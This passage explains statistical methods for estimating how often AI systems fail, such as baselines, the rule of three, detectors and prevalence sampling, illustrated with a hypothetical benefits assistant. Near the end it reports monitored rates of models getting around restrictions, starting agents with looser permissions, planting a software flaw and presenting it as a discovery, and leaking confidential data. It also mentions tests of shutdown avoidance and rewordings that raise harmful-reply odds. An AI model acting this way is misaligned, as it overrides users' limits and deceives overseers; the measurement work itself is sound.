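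### Comparing the count with a baseline

Companies with popular products can fairly complain about error counts, because a busier system makes more errors at the same rate but also gives more correct answers. Error counts also leave out the wrong information people had before the system existed. A headline about 10,000 wrong answers a day makes the benefits assistant look like a disaster even if the telephone line it replaced was worse.

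The remedy is to publish the count beside a baseline, which is the number of failures that would have occurred over the same amount of use without the AI system. If caseworkers on the telephone line would have got 0.3% of the same 10 million daily requests wrong, or 30,000 a day, then the assistant reduces wrong answers by 20,000 a day.

That net figure combines the errors that the assistant prevents with the new ones that it causes. Imagine that the agency could see how each request would have turned out both ways:

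| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 9,962,000 | 28,000 (failures avoided) |
| Assistant wrong | 8,000 (failures caused) | 2,000 |

Each day the assistant avoids 28,000 failures and causes 8,000, for a net gain of 20,000. The 8,000 people who get a wrong answer that a caseworker would have got right have good reason to complain, even though the service as a whole has improved.

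The agency can calculate the net figure from the two error rates alone, but not how many failures the assistant caused, which could be anything from none to 10,000. To find out, it would have to ask caseworkers to answer a random sample of requests without seeing the assistant's replies. This would take some staff time, but it would also show what kinds of question the agency should still send to a person.

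A net gain can also hide who bears the new errors. Suppose that a tenth of the requests are in Spanish:

| Language of request | Requests a day | Wrong answers from caseworkers | Wrong answers from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 million | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| Spanish | 1 million | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 10 million | 30,000 | 10,000 |

The total number of wrong answers falls by two thirds, while the number given to Spanish speakers triples. An agency that published only the net figure could truthfully report a large improvement without mentioning that the service had become worse for some people. It should break down both the count and the baseline by group, at least for groups that the law protects or that have fewer other ways to get help.

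Operators can also pick a flattering baseline. AI Overviews can be compared with the links that people would otherwise have used, but the result depends on which links are chosen. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. Sites that the overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. When compared with only the top link for the same searches, the overviews' sources scored slightly worse, at 0.74 against 0.78. People who usually click the first result may therefore lose a little source quality when they read the overview instead. A more direct baseline would be an older feature that did the same job. In *Auditing Google’s AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues examined overviews alongside Google's highlighted extracts, using 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy.

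A new system can also change how many questions people ask. Google reported that in its biggest markets, overviews increased searches by over 10% for the kinds of query that show them. If a million of the assistant's daily requests come from people who would never have telephoned, caseworkers couldn't have misinformed those people, so at a 0.3% error rate the baseline falls from 30,000 wrong answers to 27,000. Without the assistant, some of those people would have missed out on benefits because they got no answer, so the agency should report the extra use separately instead of treating it only as added risk.

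The same questions apply to Waymo's reports of how many crashes its robotaxis have avoided compared with human drivers. In every case, the operator should say what the baseline represents, how it was measured and whether it covers the same people and tasks.

People may react differently to a percentage than to a count, so it is best to give both in one statement. The agency's statement could read, "In the first week of November, the assistant answered 70 million requests and gave about 70,000 wrong answers (0.1%). We estimate that caseworkers would have given 210,000 wrong answers to the same requests. For requests in Spanish, the assistant gave 42,000 wrong answers, and caseworkers would have given 14,000."

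## How much testing a low failure rate requires

The agency's figure of 70,000 wrong answers a week depends on caseworkers grading a sample of replies. The rarer the failure, the more replies they have to grade. A few thousand graded replies can support a claim about the overall error rate, but a claim about the rate of serious errors requires millions.

### The rule of three

Suppose caseworkers grade *n* randomly chosen replies and find no grave error. The true rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would probably have produced at least one error. If each reply independently has probability *p* of a grave error, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

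(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To show that grave errors occur in fewer than one in a million replies, the agency must grade about 3 million randomly sampled replies and find no grave errors. The table assumes that a caseworker takes five minutes to grade a reply.

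| Claim | Clean replies needed | Time the assistant takes to produce them | Hours of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 26 seconds | 250 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 minutes | 2,500 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 43 minutes | 25,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 7 hours | 250,000 |

The assistant answers 3 million requests in a morning, but grading all the replies would take 150 caseworkers a year, so the agency has graded very few. An automated detector could check all 3 million, but it would also make mistakes.

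A system also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of handling 3 million requests without a grave error. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74%. If caseworkers find one grave error, supporting the same claim takes a sample of about 4.7 million, and if they find two, it takes about 6.3 million. The agency has to fix the sample size in advance and report every attempt, because an operator who started again after each failure would have a better than even chance of a clean sample within 14 tries, even with a true rate of one in a million.

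### Finding faults and measuring rates

The rule of three applies only to a random sample of the requests the claim covers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in normal use. Debug testers choose hard or suspicious cases, so the failure rates they measure, like those on OpenAI's hard test cases, don't describe ordinary use.

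The number of faults found is also a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

One sample can include many risky cases and still estimate the error rate on real traffic if testers correct for how they chose it. Suppose pension questions are risky and make up 1% of requests but half of the sample that caseworkers grade. The agency can calculate separate error rates for pension questions and for everything else, then combine them with weights of 1% and 99%.

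### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots, with software that flies aircraft and shuts down reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

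Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait by fixing bugs one at a time and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

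They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than the inputs arrive. Engineers can show very low failure rates for these systems in a reasonable time. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. But they warned that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A popular AI service resembles thousands of copies running at once, so its operator doesn't have to wait for inputs but still needs time to judge the answers.

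Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question through Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For someone who starts with no useful prior belief, they found that after a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is

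t₀ / (t + t₀)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so after a morning without a grave error, the agency would have only an even chance of handling the same number of requests again without one. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an engineer would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

A strong prior belief can reduce the testing required, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could usually justify such a belief. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a company's method has worked on all of its *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. That is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

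They advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such a claim. They cite a guideline for the British nuclear industry under which safety assessors could never assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. The benefits agency could likewise require a caseworker to confirm any reply that tells a claimant she has no right to housing support. It would then need a much weaker claim about the assistant, though it would still have to check how often caseworkers catch the assistant's mistakes.

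### Kalra and Paddock on test miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For a rate of *F* failures per mile, they define reliability as R = 1 − F and solve for the number of failure-free miles at confidence *C*:

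n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the easiest of the three tasks they studied, because it assumes no deaths at all. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. Showing an improvement of 20% over a known benchmark takes even more driving, if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The same formulas give the number of graded replies that the benefits agency would need:

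| Task, at 95% confidence | Deaths in self-driving cars | All errors by the assistant (0.1%) | Grave errors (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3,000 replies | 3 million replies |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 96,000 replies | 96 million replies |
| Show a rate 20% below the benchmark | 11 billion miles | 124,000 replies | 124 million replies |

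A 5% improvement over human drivers would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. For reported injuries, the failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles, which the same hundred cars could cover in two months. The benefits agency can likewise measure its overall error rate well but has little hope of measuring a modest change in grave errors by hand.

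In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) called the resulting estimate of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His objection holds for a company that already has a large fleet on the road, but Kalra and Paddock asked what a company can show before it sells the cars. Members of the public would share the road with Jones's 100,000 cars while the evidence was being collected.

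Strigini, whom Jones was answering, accepted that the calculation is normally wrong to assume that the car and the roads stay the same. He still found the calculation useful, because a company that lacks enough evidence under ideal conditions certainly lacks it under real ones.

### What prior confidence can add

Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing, but an assessor who has to describe a complete prior belief may introduce assumptions that nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". The method then uses whichever prior belief fits this statement and gives the least favourable result.

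Let ε be the failure rate in the design goal, θ the assessor's confidence that the system meets it, and *p* the higher rate that she wants to rule out. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and any other system is only just worse than *p*. After *n* trials without failure, her confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

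Suppose the benefits agency designed the assistant to make at most one grave error in 10 million replies and wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

| Prior confidence that the assistant meets its goal | Clean replies needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

With 90% prior confidence, the agency can cut the grading by almost three quarters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. But at 95%, the claim rests entirely on the prior belief, so an outsider should examine the reasons for that belief at least as closely as the test results.

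Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simulations, on how similar systems performed, and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. In a car, such a subsystem might bring the vehicle safely to a stop. The benefits agency could build a rule-based check that blocks any refusal of entitlement unless the official benefits calculator gives the same result. Engineers could verify that check far more thoroughly than they could a language model, but it would not catch other kinds of grave error.

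The method also assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to tests whose results may depend on one another. If failures occur during testing, the assessor must also state the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve.

### Evidence after an update

All these calculations apply to one version of a system, so the operator has to gather new evidence when the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They cite evidence that fixes to some large programs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

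Changes outside the model matter too. The bug that sent Claude requests to the wrong servers in 2025 affected users without any change to the model itself. How much the benefits agency has to retest depends on what the change can affect:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New income limits in the rules database | Results for questions that don't involve income | Questions about incomes near the old and new limits, plus a small random sample |
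| New instructions in the assistant's prompt | Very little, since the instructions can affect every reply | Logged requests run through both versions, plus a new random sample |
| A tool that opens claimants' files | Results for requests that don't use the tool | Tasks that use the tool, including ones where it breaks or a request is improper |
| New model | None of the measured rates | A full new sample and a gradual release |

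Running logged requests through both versions can greatly reduce grading. Suppose the agency replays 3 million requests whose original replies caseworkers have already graded, and software finds that 2% of the new replies differ in substance. Caseworkers then need to grade only those 60,000 replies, which takes 5,000 hours, instead of all 3 million, which would take 250,000. This method relies on the software detecting every change of meaning, so caseworkers should also check a sample of the replies it marks as unchanged.

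A gradual release limits the harm while the agency collects new evidence. If the agency first sends 1% of traffic to the new version, it will take 30 days to collect 3 million replies. If the update has made grave errors a hundred times more common, the trial will produce about 10 a day, compared with 1,000 a day after a full release.

Researchers have tried to formalise both ideas. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that ties each stage of a release to a conservative estimate of safe operation over the next period. It also describes methods that apply evidence from the old version to the new one by assuming the new version is an improvement. That assumption would be hard to defend for a new language model, which may be better on average but still fail on questions the old one answered correctly.

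### Repeating the same task

A random sample usually contains one reply to each request, so it can't show whether the assistant would give the same answer if asked again. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test this consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

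The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also had an AI model reword each instruction in five ways, made tools and connections fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats. They set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where possible.

Their measure of *outcome consistency* starts with the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, p̂. The score for that task is

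(2p̂ − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the measure rewards predictable results and leaves accuracy to other measures. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Another way to score repeated runs is to count a task as solved only if all *k* runs succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. A more lenient score, pass@k, requires only one success. Imagine two agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on the same four fifths of tasks, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. Over many runs, their scores would be:

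| Measure | Same tasks every time | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |

An operator can work around the first agent by having a person do the tasks it fails, but this isn't possible with the second agent because any task might fail. Inconsistency in the benefits assistant would also be unfair, because two claimants in the same circumstances could ask the same question and get opposite answers.

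Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose substantially. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

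Other results were better. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but the effect of rewording an instruction varied widely between models. Stated confidence matched average success more closely in newer models, but on GAIA it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than in older models. The newest models also broke fewer safety rules, though wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

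A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that reliability will follow as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but argue that real models are still far from perfect. That seems right, but it means their result describes present systems, and the gap could close quickly if accuracy approached 100%.

The study has several limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one software setup per benchmark. An AI judge assessed the safety violations. The temperature setting may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use, and different measures could change the overall score. The tests are also far too small to measure rare failure rates. Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 results, so even a perfect record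 would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2.3%, and the true bound would be higher because repeated runs of one task are not independent.

The benefits agency can use this kind of test to check how the assistant behaves, alongside random sampling to estimate its error rate. Caseworkers could write 500 common questions with known answers, reword each one five times and run each rewording five times. That produces 12,500 replies, and software could compare most of them with the answer key.

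### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Two newer methods are designed to estimate the rate of rare failures without grading millions of replies. Both use the fact that a language model can give different replies to the same query, so a query that looks safe in one test may have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it for each query in a small test set, then look at the most dangerous queries to see how the risk grows as the set gets larger. The steps are:

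1. Convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the number of queries in which one that bad would be expected.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives:

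| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who saw no harmful replies in a test of 1,000 queries could still learn that the model would probably produce some in wider use.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on questions that could lead models to seek power or avoid shutdown. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

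A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer before release, but too coarse for a published rate. A forecast of 10 grave errors a day could mean anything from one to 100. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. They expect the method to work for larger multiples, but they didn't test it. Using 1,000 test questions to forecast errors in the benefits assistant's 10 million daily requests would require a multiple of 10,000.

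Measuring the elicitation probabilities can itself take a lot of compute. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by calculating the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful text. This is quick, but it misses the other ways a model could give the same information.

### Estimating rare outputs with an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a more efficient way to measure the chance of a harmful reply to a given query. They first showed that checking a single reply to each request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that developers had trained to be safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when asked once,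 but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times.

Sampling every query 10,000 times is slow, so the researchers made an unsafe copy of each model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. The copy often produces harmful replies that are rare in the original model. For each one, the researchers calculated how likely the original model was to write the same text and weighted the result accordingly, a method called importance sampling.

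Suppose the unsafe copy writes 500 replies and 100 are harmful. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those 100, together they count as 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05 harmful replies. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the probability that a reply from the original model is harmful. At that rate, a tester who sampled the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

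The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, although the test used only 20 leading questions for each. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an agency that rents a commercial model would have to ask the vendor to run it. An AI judge still decides which replies are harmful, and any mistakes carry over into the estimate.

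The result also applies only to the exact query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful reply rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most dangerous rewording. A low estimate for one wording therefore gives little assurance about users who word the same request differently.

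They dealt with this by estimating the risk for many wordings and using the distribution to predict the worst case among new queries. Using 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the other 70% well. But this was a fairly easy test, because a random split leaves different wordings of the same request on both sides. The two methods can also be combined, since Angell and colleagues' method can supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues need for their forecasts.

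### New questions and hostile users

Every method here for estimating a rate in service assumes that future requests will resemble the ones tested. If parliament creates a new disability payment, people will ask the benefits assistant questions that aren't in last month's logs. The agency can reduce the problem by sampling every week and grading new topics separately until it has enough replies. Forecasts are more fragile because a few unusual requests can change the extremes that the line depends on.

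Hostile users break the assumption altogether. Someone trying to make the assistant reveal a stranger's file will try one wording, see what happens and adjust the next, rather than choose wordings at random. When he finds one that works, he can share it with thousands of others. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt in this way.

A random sample can't give a stable failure rate for such attacks, because the rate depends on how hard people try. The agency should limit its statistical claim to ordinary use and report attacks separately. It could hire skilled testers, give them a fixed amount of time and publish how many attempts they needed to get a protected file.

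## Estimating failures in live traffic

Caseworkers can grade only a tiny fraction of the assistant's 10 million daily replies. A *detector*, an automated classifier or AI judge that flags suspected failures, can check them all but makes mistakes. The agency can combine the caseworkers' grades with the detector's results to get a *prevalence estimate*, an estimate of the share of all traffic that contains a failure.

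### From a random sample to an interval

Suppose the agency wants to know how many of one day's replies misstated a rule, a deadline or an amount. Its detector catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones, though the agency doesn't know these figures yet. It can work in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the full log. The agency takes 1 million replies, a tenth of the day's traffic.
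2. Run the detector on the sample. It flags 10,890 replies and leaves 989,110 unflagged.
3. Have people label random replies from both groups. Caseworkers find 165 wrong answers among 2,000 flagged replies, and two among 20,000 unflagged ones.
4. Correct for the detector's errors by scaling each group up. The flagged group contains about 165 ÷ 2,000 × 10,890 = 898 wrong answers, and the unflagged group about 2 ÷ 20,000 × 989,110 = 99. Together that is 997 in a million, or 0.1%.
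5. Publish the estimate with its confidence interval, here about 0.08% to 0.13%. For the whole day, that means 8,000 to 13,000 wrong answers.

This is two-stage sampling. If caseworkers had labelled 22,000 replies chosen purely at random, they would have found about 22 wrong answers, and the interval would have been roughly twice as wide.

Labeling 20,000 unflagged replies turned up only two errors, but those two represent about 99 that the detector missed. Without these labels, the agency would have no idea how many errors the detector was missing. The two errors also account for much of the width of the interval, because the sample could easily have contained none or five.

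Human labels can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated flags as false positives, which left flawed training environments in use for longer. The agency can reduce this risk by not showing caseworkers whether the detector flagged a reply.

### The base-rate problem

Grave errors are a thousand times rarer than wrong answers in general, so even a better detector would mostly flag replies that contain no grave error. Suppose the agency had one that caught 90% of grave errors and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other replies. On a day with 10 grave errors in 10 million requests, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

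Medical researchers meet the same problem when they test healthy populations for a rare disease. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of failures it catches, also called recall) and *f* its false-flag rate. The share of flags that are real, in a formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for diagnostic tests, is

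sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

For the assistant, 0.09% of flags would be real cases, or about one in 1,100. Checking the flags at five minutes each would take 834 hours a day, the work of more than 100 caseworkers.

The agency therefore needs a second automated review between the detector and the caseworkers. This review could use a slower, more capable model that reads the claimant's whole conversation and looks up the relevant rule. The table assumes that the review keeps 90% of the real cases it receives.

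| False alarms that the second stage lets through | Flags left for caseworkers | Share that are real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no second stage) | 10,009 | 0.09% | 834 |
| 5% | 508 | 1.6% | 42 |
| 1% | 108 | 7.5% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 45% | 1.5 |

For half of the remaining flags to be real, the second stage would have to reject more than 99.9% of the false alarms. This is difficult because the first stage has already flagged every one of those replies as a grave error, so an error rate measured on ordinary replies would be too low. The second stage also rejects some real errors. If each stage catches 90% of the grave errors it checks, the two together catch 81%, so about two of the day's ten never reach a caseworker.

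Labelling unflagged replies can't show how many grave errors the pipeline misses. By the rule of three, a sample of 3,000 unflagged replies with no grave errors would still be consistent with 10,000 missed grave errors a day. The agency has to measure recall another way, for instance by planting known grave errors in the traffic and counting how many the pipeline catches. If it catches 81% of them, and caseworkers confirm eight real cases in a day, the best estimate is that about 10 grave errors occurred that day. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 4 to 20, and the estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

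### Correcting a raw flag rate

An operator may have only the detector's flag rate on this week's traffic, plus error rates for the detector from earlier labelling. A standard correction from epidemiology, named after Rogan and Gladen, covers this case. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in two steps. The raw flag rate *r* is made up of real failures that the detector catches and correct replies that it wrongly flags:

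r = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

The agency's general detector flagged 10,890 replies in a million, so *r* is 1.089%. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 1%, the corrected error rate is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. Using *r* as the error rate would overstate it about elevenfold.

The correction is fragile when failures are rare. Almost all the flags are then false alarms, so a small error in the false-flag rate can be larger than the failure rate itself. If the true false-flag rate were 1.05% instead of 1%, the correct estimate of the failure rate would be 0.04%. If the agency used 1.1%, it would estimate a negative number of wrong answers.

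Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to AI judges and give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the detector's measured error rates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

Here *n* is the number of replies the detector checked, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of correct and wrong replies that people labelled to measure the detector. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The adjustments matter because Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes.

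For the assistant, the middle term dominates. With 20,000 labelled correct replies, the estimate would be 0.1% plus or minus 0.16 percentage points, which is close to useless. Two-stage sampling did far better with a similar number of labels because it had caseworkers check that day's flags directly instead of subtracting an assumed number of false alarms.

The correction is more useful for benchmark scores, where failures are common. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above that, so strong and weak models look more alike than they are. In one of their cases, about 200 labelled answers narrow the interval to ten percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 80%.

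### Prediction-powered inference

A newer family of methods starts from the human labels and uses the AI judge only to adjust them. In *prediction-powered inference*, people label a small random sample from the same traffic, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one. A version known as PPI++ calculates

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

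Suppose the agency wants to know what share of replies are unclear. Caseworkers label 1,000 replies and find that 12% are. The AI judge flags 15% of the same 1,000 replies but only 13% of a million others, which suggests that the labelled sample contains more unclear replies than usual. With λ at 0.8, the estimate becomes 12% + 0.8 × (13% − 15%) = 10.4%. If the judge generally flags too many replies, the excess raises both of its rates and largely cancels out.

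The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the rate from human labels barely changes. This protects the estimate from a bad judge but limits the gain in precision. For the assistant's wrong answers, the best λ is about 0.08, and the interval would shrink by less than 4%. When failures are this rare, using the detector to choose which replies people label helps much more.

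*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when corrected scores go wrong. It measures a judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or *s − f*. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0. Errors in the Rogan–Gladen correction grow in proportion to 1/J, so with a weak judge, the corrected score can be worse than the raw one.

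It is riskier to measure a judge's errors on one model and reuse the result for another. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still holds when the mix of questions changes if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler found that this condition can fail badly. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. He recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any comparison. The benefits agency would therefore need to label new replies after every model update, even if the detector hasn't changed.

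However, a high J doesn't guarantee a useful estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. The agency's general detector has a J of 0.89, far above those of the judges in Fiedler's biology test, but its corrected rate was still almost useless.

### Prevalence on online platforms

Social media companies have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers. Meta publishes the prevalence of violating content, which is its estimate of the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. YouTube's violative view rate is a similar measure for videos. Both companies sample what people viewed and have reviewers label the samples.

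The share of views that go to rule-breaking posts is a better measure of failure than the number of posts a company removes, because it shows how often people saw those posts. Removals can rise either because more people break the rules or because the company gets better at catching them. AI answers that many people see should be counted by views too, so a false AI Overview for a popular search should count once for each person it was shown to.

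Both measures leave out severity, since a view of a mildly crude clip counts as much as a view of a terrorist recruitment video. Neither covers posts that the company wrongly took down. Both also depend on the company's own rules, so a company could lower its figure by permitting more content.

Views of policy-violating content are so rare that a simple random sample wastes most of its labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system, run daily for more than a year, that uses a machine-learning model to give risky and widely seen content a higher chance of being sampled. The system then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a one in 100 chance counts as 100 items. The same daily sample also provides separate estimates by country, part of the product and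 age of the content.

An AI model labels the sampled items, and the operators check it against items with known labels. The weights correct for how the system chose items but not for labelling errors, so when violations are rare, the rate at which the model wrongly flags items matters as much as it does for the benefits assistant. The operators keep the actual prevalence confidential for sensitive policies and publish only relative results, so outsiders have a good description of the method but can't check the rate.

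### What "below 0.01%" means at Anthropic

AI developers have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally and released it to a small group of customers in 2026. The model's system card reports how often automated monitors found certain behaviours in internal use, as a share of completions (single outputs from the model).

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Per million completions |
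|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions to finish a task | Below 0.01% | Under 100 |
| Starting other AI agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% | Under 100 |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and presenting it as a discovery | Below 0.0002% | Under 2 |
| Sharing confidential information through web pages that outsiders could open | Below 0.0002% | Under 2 |

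Many of the cases came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic saw no clear instance of the dishonest behaviour in Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's later system card covering Mythos 5.1 uses the same wording, "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", for another set of behaviours.

These are rates of detected behaviour. If reviewers have removed all the false alarms, the true rate is the detected rate divided by the pipeline's recall:

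| Recall of the whole pipeline | True rate if the detected rate is 0.01% | True rate if the detected rate is 0.0002% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011% | 0.00022% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.02% |

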